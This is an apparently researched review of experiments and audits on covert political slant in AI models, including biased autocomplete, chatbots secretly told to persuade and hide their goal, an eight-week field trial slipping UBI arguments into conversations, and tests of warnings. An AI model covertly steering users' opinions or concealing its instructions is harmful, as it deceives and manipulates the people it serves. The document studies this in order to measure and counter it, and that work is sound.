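In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. Some wrote without help. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers set up to favour testing, and could insert them by pressing tab. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. In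 scale points, this is about as large as the effect of one session of overt persuasion in the basic income study by Velez and colleagues.

The autocomplete suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments. Writing with a biased tool therefore seems to influence people more than just reading its arguments, perhaps because they put one side's case into their own words. But the autocomplete group saw the arguments repeatedly while writing their essays, whereas the other group read them once beforehand, so timing and repetition may explain part of the difference.

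About 30% of the autocomplete users accepted none of the suggestions, but their opinions shifted too. Seeing the suggestions may be enough to shift opinions, although these users chose to ignore the text and may differ from the rest in other ways.

For the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before the writing task. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative, depending on the topic. People who saw the suggestions again shifted their opinions towards them, while the opinions of people who wrote without them did not change. Most people who saw the suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the tool had influenced them.

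Some of the same researchers had found a similar effect earlier. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A biased writing assistant changed the views expressed in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and their answers in a survey afterwards. Fisher and colleagues note that other autocomplete research has found no influence, so the effect may depend on the task.

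The later experiments' results are harder to attribute to participants' ignorance, because most Americans have heard the arguments about the death penalty, whereas few have an opinion on the Lacey Act. However, the researchers chose which side the suggestions took.

### Models without an instruction to lean

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment on latent slant in conversation, conducted with 935 registered US voters before Joe Biden withdrew from the 2024 presidential race. Of these, 695 exchanged five rounds of messages about Biden's and Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone, but all three models' replies favoured Biden, whichever candidate the participant supported.

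Participants divided 100 points between the candidates before and after the conversation. Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4. If everyone who gave a candidate more than half their points is counted as voting for that candidate, Biden's lead grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. That widely quoted increase compares the same people before and after, without subtracting any change in the control group of 240 people, who wrote down their own political thoughts instead. Compared with that group, participants who talked to a model moved towards Biden by 1.5 to 2.3 points on the 100-point scale, depending on the model.

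Llama 3, the model that favoured Biden most, moved undecided participants furthest, from 50 to 57 points for Biden. But it moved Trump supporters least, from 6.8 to 7.6, and some of them complained about its politics. GPT-4, which favoured Biden least, moved Trump supporters from 8.2 to 11.5. A company trying to win over opponents might therefore gain more from a mild slant than from a blatant one.

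Potter and colleagues cannot say what caused the shift, because their control group did not talk with an AI. The effect could have come from the models' political lean, from information that any balanced conversation would have supplied, or from something else about the exchange.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, designed a sharper test and found no effect from latent slant. They measured how various models answered survey questions on gun control, immigration, police and taxes, then picked the models with the most liberal and most conservative answers on each topic. In the experiment, 1,523 people considered a proposal on each topic. They gave a yes-or-no answer immediately on some topics and after a three-minute conversation with a model on others. The researchers told some models to argue one side and told others only to stay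 on topic and behave naturally.

Models behaving naturally had an estimated effect of −0.2 percentage points on whether people ended up on the model's side. Instructing a model to argue a side, without participants' knowledge, raised the effect by 10.6 points.

The main comparison was between models at opposite ends of the range, so it would miss a lean they all shared. Nearly all current models answer such surveys to the left of the average voter. But a shared liberal lean would have made people who talked with either kind of model more liberal than the comparison group, and there was no sign of this. People in the comparison group had either no conversation or one with a model told to present both sides.

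These findings can be reconciled with those of Potter and colleagues. The plausible range for the natural models extends to an odds ratio of 1.17, or at most about 4 percentage points in an evenly split vote, so it could include an effect of 2 points. A yes-or-no question also misses people whose views shift without changing sides, and some participants typed nothing during the three minutes. The newer models may also have given more balanced answers in conversation than in the survey. One conversation with a model that has no instruction to lean probably has an effect of between zero and about 2 points on a 100-point scale. A hidden instruction can make the effect several times larger.

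### Obscure topics, strong instructions and immediate questions

Several of these experiments used topics about which people had few existing beliefs. Fisher and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics on purpose, because people often consult an assistant about things they don't know. Like the results of Epstein's experiments with foreign elections, these results apply better to a local ballot question than to a choice between two well-known parties.

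The instructions were also stronger than a cautious company would use. On a standard political questionnaire, Fisher and colleagues' neutral chatbot declined to take a position on 76% of the questions, while the conservative one declined on 6% and the liberal one on none. The researchers then added instructions for each topic. Even so, only 54% of the people who used a slanted version thought it was probably or definitely biased. A weaker slant would be harder to notice, but it would probably move opinion less.

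All the studies measured opinions within minutes, and none reported a later follow-up, so they cannot show whether the effect of unannounced slant fades faster or more slowly than that of overt persuasion. It might fade more slowly if people remember the slanted content as plain information, or faster because they paid less attention to it.

### Warnings that failed and warnings that worked

Warnings about bias have had mixed results. If slant works partly because people believe an answer is neutral, a warning should weaken it, and warnings on search pages did reduce the effect of biased rankings. But when Williams-Ceci and colleagues told people that the autocomplete suggestions were biased, either before or straight after they wrote, their opinions shifted just as much as without a warning.

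Fisher and colleagues gave participants no warning and found something similar. People who recognised their chatbot's bias shifted their opinions about as much as people who did not. This is weak evidence, because only about 50 people in each party recognised the bias and they were not a random group. People who said they knew more than average about AI were somewhat less affected, but this was clear only among Democrats discussing conservative topics.

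Other warnings did reduce persuasion. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that rent control increases the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT was instructed to argue for most economists' view and to stay truthful. Among participants who saw no message beforehand, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

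A general message that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts made no measurable difference. A message that ChatGPT's training data leaned against the participant's own party reduced the effect by 23%. Adding facts and a photograph that linked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to the opposing party reduced it by 28% (plausible range 16% to 40%). For example, Democrats read about his donation to Trump's inauguration, and Republicans read about his donations to Democrats.

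*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested warnings that mentioned no party. They said that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may emphasise one side of an issue. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans then talked with a chatbot that tried to change their view on housing policy or one of 15 other political questions. Across both experiments, the warnings reduced opinion change by 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%).

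That percentage depends on how the results are combined. Without a warning, opinions moved by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the reductions in points instead of percentages, they got 2.1 points, or about a quarter of 8.4. The two averages probably give different weight to topics on which the chatbot had little effect even without a warning. The warning clearly helped, but "by half" may overstate the reduction.

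*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared two kinds of disclosure among 1,500 UK adults. A prominent "AI-generated" label had no meaningful effect, with opinions moving by 13.1 points with it and 12.6 without it. Almost everyone already knew they were talking to a chatbot. When the researchers also showed people the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

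| Task | What people learned | Effect on opinion change |
|---|---|---|
| Writing with autocomplete | The suggestions are biased | No reduction |
| Discussing economics | AI systems can be biased | No reduction |
| Discussing economics | The training data leans against your party | 23% smaller |
| Discussing economics | The same, plus the chief executive's politics | 28% smaller |
| Discussing UK policies | This is an AI | No reduction |
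| Discussing UK policies | This is an AI, and these are its instructions | About half |
| Discussing US policies | AI can be prompted to persuade | A quarter to a half smaller |

### Task, wording or party

The autocomplete warning may have failed partly because of the task. Every warning that worked came before a conversation with a chatbot that openly argued for a position, so people could argue back. In the economics experiment, participants who saw the strongest message wrote more and disputed more of what ChatGPT told them. In the UK experiment, those who saw the chatbot's instructions also reported more counterarguing. People who saw a warning on a search page could respond by opening other results, and many did.

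A person writing with autocomplete is not debating anyone. Williams-Ceci and colleagues suggest that people may change their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find one side's arguments easier to recall. Knowing that the tool is biased would not necessarily prevent any of these effects.

The wording of a warning also matters, since different warnings had different effects on the same task. The general message in the economics experiment described bias as a flaw that developers try to correct, and advised people to treat AI systems as helpful tools. Orchinik and Rand's message was equally general about politics but warned of deliberate persuasion. People in the UK experiment also became more resistant after learning what the chatbot was trying to do, but not after learning only that it was an AI.

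A partisan cue can reduce persuasion, but Orchinik and Rand's message did so without one. In their second experiment, telling people which side the chatbot would argue for reduced opinion change by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general message alone, a difference well within chance. In the economics experiment, a partisan cue reduced persuasion even in the milder version, which described only a lean in the training data and made no claim of deliberate persuasion.

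For autocomplete, the effect of the task is still hard to separate from the effect of the warning's wording. Dolan describes the warning as telling people about bias in the suggestions, which is closer to the general message that failed in the economics experiment than to Orchinik and Rand's message. Giving Orchinik and Rand's message to people who write with biased autocomplete would show whether better wording is enough.

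The partisan warning also made people less willing to accept the truthful arguments ChatGPT gave in the economics experiment. Without a message, 34.4% of participants completely abandoned their misconception, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest warning. Those who saw the strongest warning also trusted AI chatbots slightly less in general. A politician could use the same tactic against an honest assistant. Orchinik and Rand's message did not significantly reduce trust in AI, but they tested it only against chatbots instructed to persuade, so its effect on people's use of accurate answers is unknown.

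None of these experiments tested whether a warning works when the slant is in a summary or an ordinary factual answer, where the reader may see no argument to resist. The most useful disclosure would have to come from the company that set the slant, because outsiders cannot normally see an assistant's instructions. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. That kind of disclosure had no effect in the UK experiment.

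## An eight-week field experiment with a covertly slanted assistant

Velez and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of covert slant in everyday use. They built an assistant, let people get used to it, and then for eight weeks had it slip arguments about universal basic income (UBI) into some users' ordinary conversations.

### The assistant and its hidden instruction

In June and July 2026, the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Of these, 4,423, fewer than one in 1,000, completed the first survey and joined. The assistant offered web search, file uploads and voice conversations, much like ChatGPT or Claude. It ran on V3.2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but users could switch to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another assistant could import a document describing their preferences, so the new assistant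 could tailor its replies from the start.

For the first four weeks, the assistant had no instruction about UBI. The researchers paid participants to use it for tasks such as planning a trip or checking political claims, and average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. They then randomly divided 3,160 people who had stayed active into three groups. In the covert group of 1,422, the assistant received a hidden instruction to argue about UBI. The control group of 1,106 kept the unmodified assistant. The overt group of 632 also kept the unmodified assistant, but at the end of the eight weeks each person had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued about UBI.

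The assistant had a hidden instruction to watch for conversations that already touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare. In those conversations it could add one or two sentences about UBI, at most once and only where they fitted. It argued against UBI with supporters and for it with opponents. If a second model flagged a closing paragraph about UBI as forced, the system deleted it before the user saw it. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

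Velez and colleagues picked UBI because they expected opinions on it to move easily. American politicians rarely discuss it, and figures as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have backed similar ideas. It also fits into everyday talk about work and money. AI companies have a plausible motive to promote it, since Sam Altman chairs a non-profit that has studied cash payments as a response to jobs lost to AI.

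At the end, 2,566 people answered three questions about UBI, with a response rate of 81% in every group. The overt group then had its conversation while the other groups chatted about autumn. Afterward, everyone answered the questions again.

### How often the assistant raised the topic

The covert group had 92,308 conversations, or about 65 per person. The assistant mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of them, or roughly two per person, but four in ten people never saw a mention.

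After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen a mention, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on the home page. These changes helped raise the share to 60%, which they estimate would otherwise have taken another 11 weeks.

Tests before launch had suggested that the assistant would bring up UBI far more often. When the researchers replayed 100 opening messages from the first four weeks, the assistant brought it up in 30% of conversations when instructed to support UBI and 23% when instructed to oppose it. People were doing paid tasks during those weeks, including research on economic data, which may explain part of the gap. Relying on test messages could lead researchers to overestimate the reach of a slanted instruction several times over.

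Most conversations gave the assistant no opportunity to slant its answers politically. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of them, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%. The war in Iran came up in 0.7%, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. About 0.7% concerned the November midterm elections, and Anthropic has found a similarly small share among Claude's American users.

The assistant also didn't bring up UBI in most of the conversations where it could have. By a broader count, which includes any conversation with a message that might lead the assistant to raise UBI, each person had about 18 such conversations, and the assistant mentioned UBI in 11% of them. A company could instruct its assistant to bring up a policy more often, but users would then be more likely to notice.

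The assistant did not always argue its assigned side when it mentioned UBI. Its arguments in favour were usually direct, but when it opposed the policy, it often acknowledged the benefits before expressing doubt. Only 44% of the covert group had at least one conversation in which the assistant clearly argued its side, and the average was 1.2 such conversations per person.

### Eight weeks against one conversation

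The table compares the covert group and the overt group with people who received no persuasion. Plausible ranges are in brackets.

| Measure | Covert, eight weeks | Overt, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| UBI index, in SD | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Movement on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Yes-or-no vote on $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

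Eight weeks of covert persuasion therefore had about a tenth of the effect of one open argument. Its effect in scale points was the same as that of a single campaign advert on a candidate's favourability, which Coppock and colleagues measured at 0.049.

The covert effect is barely statistically significant, and the lower end of its plausible range is zero. The researchers had predicted the effect's direction and preregistered a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than the usual two-sided test.

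The yes-or-no result is less reassuring than its average of 1 point suggests, because the range runs from a small backfire to a gain of more than 3 points, which would decide a close referendum. The experiment is good evidence that covert persuasion had a far smaller effect than overt persuasion, but much weaker evidence that covert persuasion could never change the result of a vote.

In each of seven weekly surveys, participants also answered one of the three UBI questions. The effect was not significant in any survey, and the estimates, which ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, showed no clear growth. This is expected for the first five weeks, when two-thirds of the covert group had not yet seen a mention.

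The covert assistant did better when it argued for UBI. Opponents of the policy moved 0.057 SD towards it, while supporters moved 0.022 SD away. Supporters were not harder to persuade, since they moved more than opponents in the overt conversations (0.42 SD versus 0.22 SD). The covert assistant was probably less persuasive against UBI because it argued that side less often and hedged more. These comparisons are only suggestive because the researchers made them after seeing the data.

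### Why rarity explains only part of the gap

An obvious explanation for the small effect is that the assistant seldom got the chance to argue. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who met the intended argument by only 51 percentage points. If those conversations had worked as well as the overt one, the average effect across the group would have been

0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 SD.

The measured effect was 0.034 SD, less than a fifth of that. Even the complier effect, which covers only people the argument reached, was about 0.07 SD (plausible range 0 to 0.136), far below 0.36. The effect was cut roughly in half because the conversations were rare, and the remainder fell by about four-fifths because the conversations that did take place were weak.

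Length may explain much of that weakness. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences naming UBI totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt one. If persuasion rose in proportion to words, 54 words would produce about 0.09 SD, close to the complier effect. The match is rough, because the people whom the argument reached had nearly three such conversations each on average. A passing remark also gives the user little reason to object, so the assistant has no objection to answer, whereas an open argument consists entirely of that exchange.

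Part of the covert effect had probably faded by the time of the survey. The overt group answered the questions straight after its conversation, while someone in the covert group might have read the argument weeks before. About a quarter of the people surveyed had a conversation with an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before they answered. Among them, the complier effect was 0.14 SD, or two-fifths of the overt effect. It fell to 0.087 SD when the researchers widened the window to seven days. But people were in these groups because of what they chose to talk about, so they may differ from the rest in other ways.

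Velez and colleagues also tested whether more exposure produced more persuasion. They used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the assistant would have a chance to persuade them. Within the covert group, the third of participants with the most predicted chances had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions did not shift more.

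The researchers take this as a sign that the message itself did little. But if each persuasive conversation added the same small amount, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD more than the bottom third, and the experiment was too small to detect that. The result rules out a large gain from each extra conversation, but not small gains that add up slowly.

Weak models are a less likely explanation. Before launch, the researchers had 1,000 people each hold one conversation. Some talked with a model that argued openly about UBI, and others talked about an unrelated topic. DeepSeek's model moved opinion by 0.56 SD and Claude moved it by 0.82 SD.

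### When the researchers chose the topic

A smaller experiment on the same platform shows how a hidden instruction can affect users when they discuss the subject it covers. For nine days in July, before the UBI experiment began, the researchers randomly assigned all 4,423 participants to one of two versions of the assistant and paid them to discuss social media with it. One version argued that social media is good for mental health, did not bring up harms unprompted, and steered web searches towards supporting evidence. The other presented both sides. Both were told to conceal their instructions.

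People who used the slanted version moved 0.168 SD towards its position (plausible range 0.095 to 0.240), nearly half the effect of the overt UBI conversation. Three weeks later, 0.101 SD remained. The table shows how the effect changed after the first survey. Positive numbers mean movement towards the view that social media is harmless or beneficial.

| Question, in SD | At first | 3 weeks | 5 weeks | 8 weeks | 9 weeks |
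|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five questions | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Scientists agree it harms mental health | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Too much use harms young people | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| It does more good than harm | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Ban it for children under 16 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

About a third of the overall effect remained after five weeks, close to the 36% to 42% that Hackenburg and colleagues found remaining a month after overt persuasion. By nine weeks, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. These estimates are imprecise, but they provide no evidence that covert slant fades more slowly than open argument.

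The effect also varied by question. Participants became less sure that social media harms young people and that scientists think it does, and the change in what they thought scientists believe lasted longest. Their opinion on banning social media for children, the only policy question, did not measurably change. At least in one short task, an assistant can apparently change people's factual beliefs without changing their policy views.

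This experiment is closer than the UBI one to a voter asking an assistant about a ballot measure, because the user raises the subject and the assistant only has to slant its answer. However, the researchers did not preregister the experiment, the task was paid, and the instruction was more forceful than the one about UBI. Together, the two results still suggest that a company would gain more by slanting its assistant's answers to political questions than by working politics into conversations about other things.

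### What covert slant costs the company

Velez and colleagues argue that slant also has a commercial downside. Compared with the control group, people in the covert group were more inclined to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them and felt biased, by 0.13 and 0.12 SD respectively. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 SD each. On five-point scales, the instruction lowered willingness to keep using the assistant by 0.14 points and moved opinion on UBI by 0.05 points.

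The evidence for this downside is weak. The researchers added these questions after the eight weeks had begun, and each difference is barely statistically significant. Trust in the assistant did not fall. The covert group sent about four fewer messages per person than the others, a difference well within what chance could produce. Use is a poor measure here, though, because participants lost money if they stopped using the assistant.

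Users would probably notice a more forceful slant more easily and like the replies less. Participants rated the overt chatbot 1.55 SD more likely to be trying to persuade them than a chatbot that discussed autumn, and 1.28 SD more biased. The researchers also reran 437 opening messages from covert conversations with the overt instruction, then scored both replies using a model trained to predict people's preferences. The covert reply scored higher in 67% of cases.

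People may notice bias less when they have no view to defend. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book from a catalogue. They had secretly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. When a chatbot listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose one. When it also tried to persuade them while hiding its intent, 40.7% did, and only 14.6% reported noticing any bias. People who shopped with a chatbot were more satisfied than people who used a search page.

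That was a single session about books, and few people mind which of several unfamiliar novels an assistant recommends. Even so, once Salvi and colleagues revealed which books the chatbot had been promoting, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about 5 percentage points.

How much a slant puts users off also depends on whom it disagrees with. Velez and colleagues' assistant argued against every user who had an opinion, which is likely to annoy people. A company promoting one side would tell many of its users what they already believe, and people tend to like that. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three assistants for personal advice, one that agreed with them, one that was neutral and one that challenged them. Of these people, 54.6% most wanted to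 continue with the one that agreed.

Some people already choose assistants by their politics. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money. Habit was also strong, with 71% of participants returning to a model they had preferred before. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports another experiment, in which 88.8% of liberals picked a left-leaning fact-checking chatbot over a right-leaning one, and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

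A slanted assistant could therefore keep its sympathisers and lose mainly its opponents. That would limit the company's financial loss but leave it with fewer people to convert. Opponents who stay may also become warier. In the economics experiment in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who read the strongest message about ChatGPT's bias against their party were 0.20 SD less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

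### What helped and hindered the assistant

Several features of the UBI experiment made covert persuasion easier than usual. Few participants had firm opinions on the issue, and no party was campaigning on it. Participants had to hold ten conversations a week to be paid, and the researchers added prompts to steer the conversations towards economics. An assistant would have fewer chances to persuade people about abortion or the choice of a president, and their opinions would be firmer.

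Other features of the experiment limited the assistant's influence. The instruction allowed only a sentence or two, once per conversation. The researchers did not train a model for persuasion, although such training had made some models more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. They also did not slant the sources the assistant cited about UBI. Only 28% of participants ever switched to Claude, the more persuasive of the two models in the pre-launch trial. All participants had read when they joined that they might encounter persuasive material, so they may have been more alert than ordinary users.

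A company could also slant answers on many issues instead of one. Someone who never asks about incomes might ask about rents, schools or crime, and each answer could lean the same way. Velez and colleagues point out that this would give outside testers more slanted replies to find. Their experiment doesn't measure how much this broader slant would change votes.

The sample is another reason for caution because it did not match the registered voters in the three states. Democrats made up 51.5% of participants but 39.3% of registered voters, while Republicans made up 16.4% and 31.3%. Participants were also more likely to have voted in 2024. Less politically engaged people might have shifted their opinions more, though they would probably have raised economic topics less often.

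The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the first effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how much of either UBI effect lasted.

### Do people become easier to influence over time?

Participants had used the assistant for only four weeks when it began to argue about UBI. Someone who has relied on the same assistant for years might trust it more, and trust may increase the effect. The covert effect was 0.060 SD among people who trusted the assistant beforehand and 0.021 SD among those who did not, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

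Studies on other topics disagree about whether an assistant's influence grows with repeated use. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with an assistant for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The assistant had access to earlier conversations in one group, a profile of the user from a long questionnaire in another, and no information about the user in a third. In all three groups, people felt closer to the assistant and found it more competent and useful as the days passed. Their reported readiness to take its advice rose by about 0.08 SD per session.

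At first, personalisation had the opposite effect. After the first session, readiness to take advice was 0.35 SD lower in the memory group and 0.41 SD lower in the profile group than in the group with the ordinary assistant. The profile group then caught up somewhat faster. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an assistant that seems to know too much too soon may put people off. But the memory group's assistant had nothing to remember in the first session, so that group's lower score probably came from the instruction to personalise rather than from any personal information.

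If the same happened with politics, an assistant could gain influence in the first days of use, whether or not it knew anything about the user. But that influence may not keep growing. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to an agreeing, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant, for three weeks. Those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it every other day. People with the agreeing or neutral assistant felt increasingly understood, but their intention to act on its advice did not rise.

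The longest of these studies included politics but didn't report whether opinions changed. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults chat with a model every weekday for four weeks about either personal matters or UK policy debates. They varied how warm the model was and whether it remembered past conversations. Memory had little effect on most measures. The warmer models scored 11 points higher than the colder ones on a 100-point scale of engagement at the first session, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. People who discussed policy relied on the model less than those who discussed personal matters, so trust gained through personal advice may not carry over fully to politics.

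*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) looked at loneliness and dependence, and found that people who trusted their chatbot more were also more emotionally dependent on it. This correlation doesn't show that trust makes people easier to persuade.

Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) asked about changes of opinion in *Talk2AI*, recording 770 Italian adults in four weekly conversations about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety over mathematics. Everyone talked with an AI, and the researchers did not compare slanted models with neutral ones, so the data can show how people's answers changed from week to week but not how much of the change a slanted assistant would cause.

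## Audits of what deployed assistants say about politics

A slanted assistant can move opinion at scale only if the products people use are slanted. In most persuasion experiments, researchers introduced the slant themselves. Audits look for slant in companies' own models by sending them controlled questions or recording what real users see. The results depend heavily on the method. Within two weeks of each other in autumn 2026, one audit found that an OpenAI model chose Democrats 97% of the time, and another found that ChatGPT almost never recommended anyone.

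### Quizzes and matched questions

The simplest method is to give an assistant a political quiz written for people. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports a 2025 test of seven chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Grok, and two from conservative social media companies, Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search. The researchers used the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test and a 16-question quiz from Pew Research. They asked each question three times and kept the most common answer. If a chatbot declined to answer, they told it up to five more times to pick an option.

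Most of the mainstream chatbots that answered the questions scored left of centre. Gemini repeatedly refused to answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than the version before it. Arya scored at the conservative end of both quizzes, but its answers to 42.5% of the questions changed when the researchers asked them again.

On the Political Compass quiz, Grok had moved clearly to the right since a 2024 test, but Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Quiz scores also don't measure slant in the sources an assistant cites. Truth Search scored as left-leaning even though it cited only a handful of outlets, all of them conservative.

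A political lean measured by questionnaire may also disappear when the questions become concrete. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, cites a study in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. This fits the persuasion experiment by Aldahoul's team, which picked models for their extreme survey answers and found that ordinary conversations with them did not shift opinion.

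OpenAI and Anthropic use matched questions instead. OpenAI grades answers to about 500 prompts worded with five different political slants. Anthropic asks its model for opposing positions on the same issue and compares the responses. Both tests are closer to how people use assistants, but they stop after a single question, so they miss anything that depends on what the user said earlier. Anthropic has released its test for others to run. Brookings complains that OpenAI gave outsiders no way to reproduce its test and little detail on how it wrote the prompts.

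### Asking whom to vote for

On 21 October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in nearly 500 American races. The studio told the models to give one name and not to hedge. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), GPT picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok picked the Republican in 92%. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, so the models were not simply naming the likely winner.

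These percentages leave out refusals. In the main sample of 479 races, each model gave 1,437 responses, three per race. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, reports that these included 313 refusals by GPT and 375 by Grok. With refusals counted, GPT picked Democrats 75% of the time and Grok picked Republicans 66% of the time. When the researchers turned off web search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43.

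Convovo reached the models through the API, which software developers use to build models into their own products. The ChatGPT and Grok apps declined the same question, and OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect what ChatGPT's users see. Parikh replied that simple prompts could get the apps to make recommendations too, and that these largely matched the earlier ones (Сизов, 2026, *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*). The test is good evidence of which way each model leans when forced to choose, but it shows little about what an ordinary user reads, because few people forbid an assistant to mention the other side.

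In countries with many parties, an assistant can favour some parties without leaning left or right overall. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* describes a Danish study, published in April 2026, of models including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Stephanie Brandl and colleagues created fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a newspaper's election quiz, then asked the models to recommend a party to each. The models recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance far too often. Some models never made the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats their first choice.

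The favoured parties range from the far left to the free-market right, so a general left-wing lean can't explain the pattern, although all three neglected parties are on the right. Brandl's team also had the models take the quiz themselves, and the models came out at the centre or left of it. The models could draw only on their training, so an app that searches the web may give different results.

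The Dutch data protection authority compared four chatbots with two established voting-advice websites before the October 2025 election. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that one of the same two parties ranked first in over 56% of the chatbots' answers, and in over 80% for one chatbot. The far-right PVV ranked first in about 30% of cases and the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in about 25%, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). The chatbots directed voters with right-wing views to the PVV and voters with left-wing views to GroenLinks-PvdA, drawing recommendations away from every other party.

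The favourite was different when 47 employees of the Dutch broadcaster BNR asked ChatGPT which single party to vote for if they wanted the country to do well. It named the liberal party D66 in three-quarters of cases, according to IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for*. The employees had given no political views, so the answers were based only on the model's own associations.

Assistants that decline to recommend a party can still steer users towards one. Before Hungary's 2026 election, the civil rights group Liberties gave ChatGPT and Gemini sets of beliefs that matched those of Hungarian parties. Gemini openly recommended the governing party, Fidesz, to a user with matching beliefs. In the other cases Liberties describes, the assistants offered analyses that pointed users towards a party, sometimes right after declining to choose for them.

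### Loaded wording

People rarely phrase political questions neutrally. Someone who writes "illegal immigrants" probably has different politics from someone who writes "undocumented migrants". Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow such cues in *Framing the Narrative*. They asked seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and three closed ones about ten disputed topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Each question had two versions that differed only in their loaded terms.

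Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. The table splits these averages by the form of the answer.

| Models | Multiple choice | Written answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Closed | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

Reversals were much rarer in the written answers, which are closer to what people read. Among the closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9% of pairs on multiple-choice questions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%.

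Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used three AI models as judges to score the written answers. The reversal rate for open-weight models' written answers ranged from 7.8% to 20.5%, depending on the judge. In a sample of 200 answers, the judges' middle rating fell on the same side as the human raters' in 80.5% of cases. The exact reversal rate is therefore uncertain, but with every judge, answers moved on average towards the side whose vocabulary the question used.

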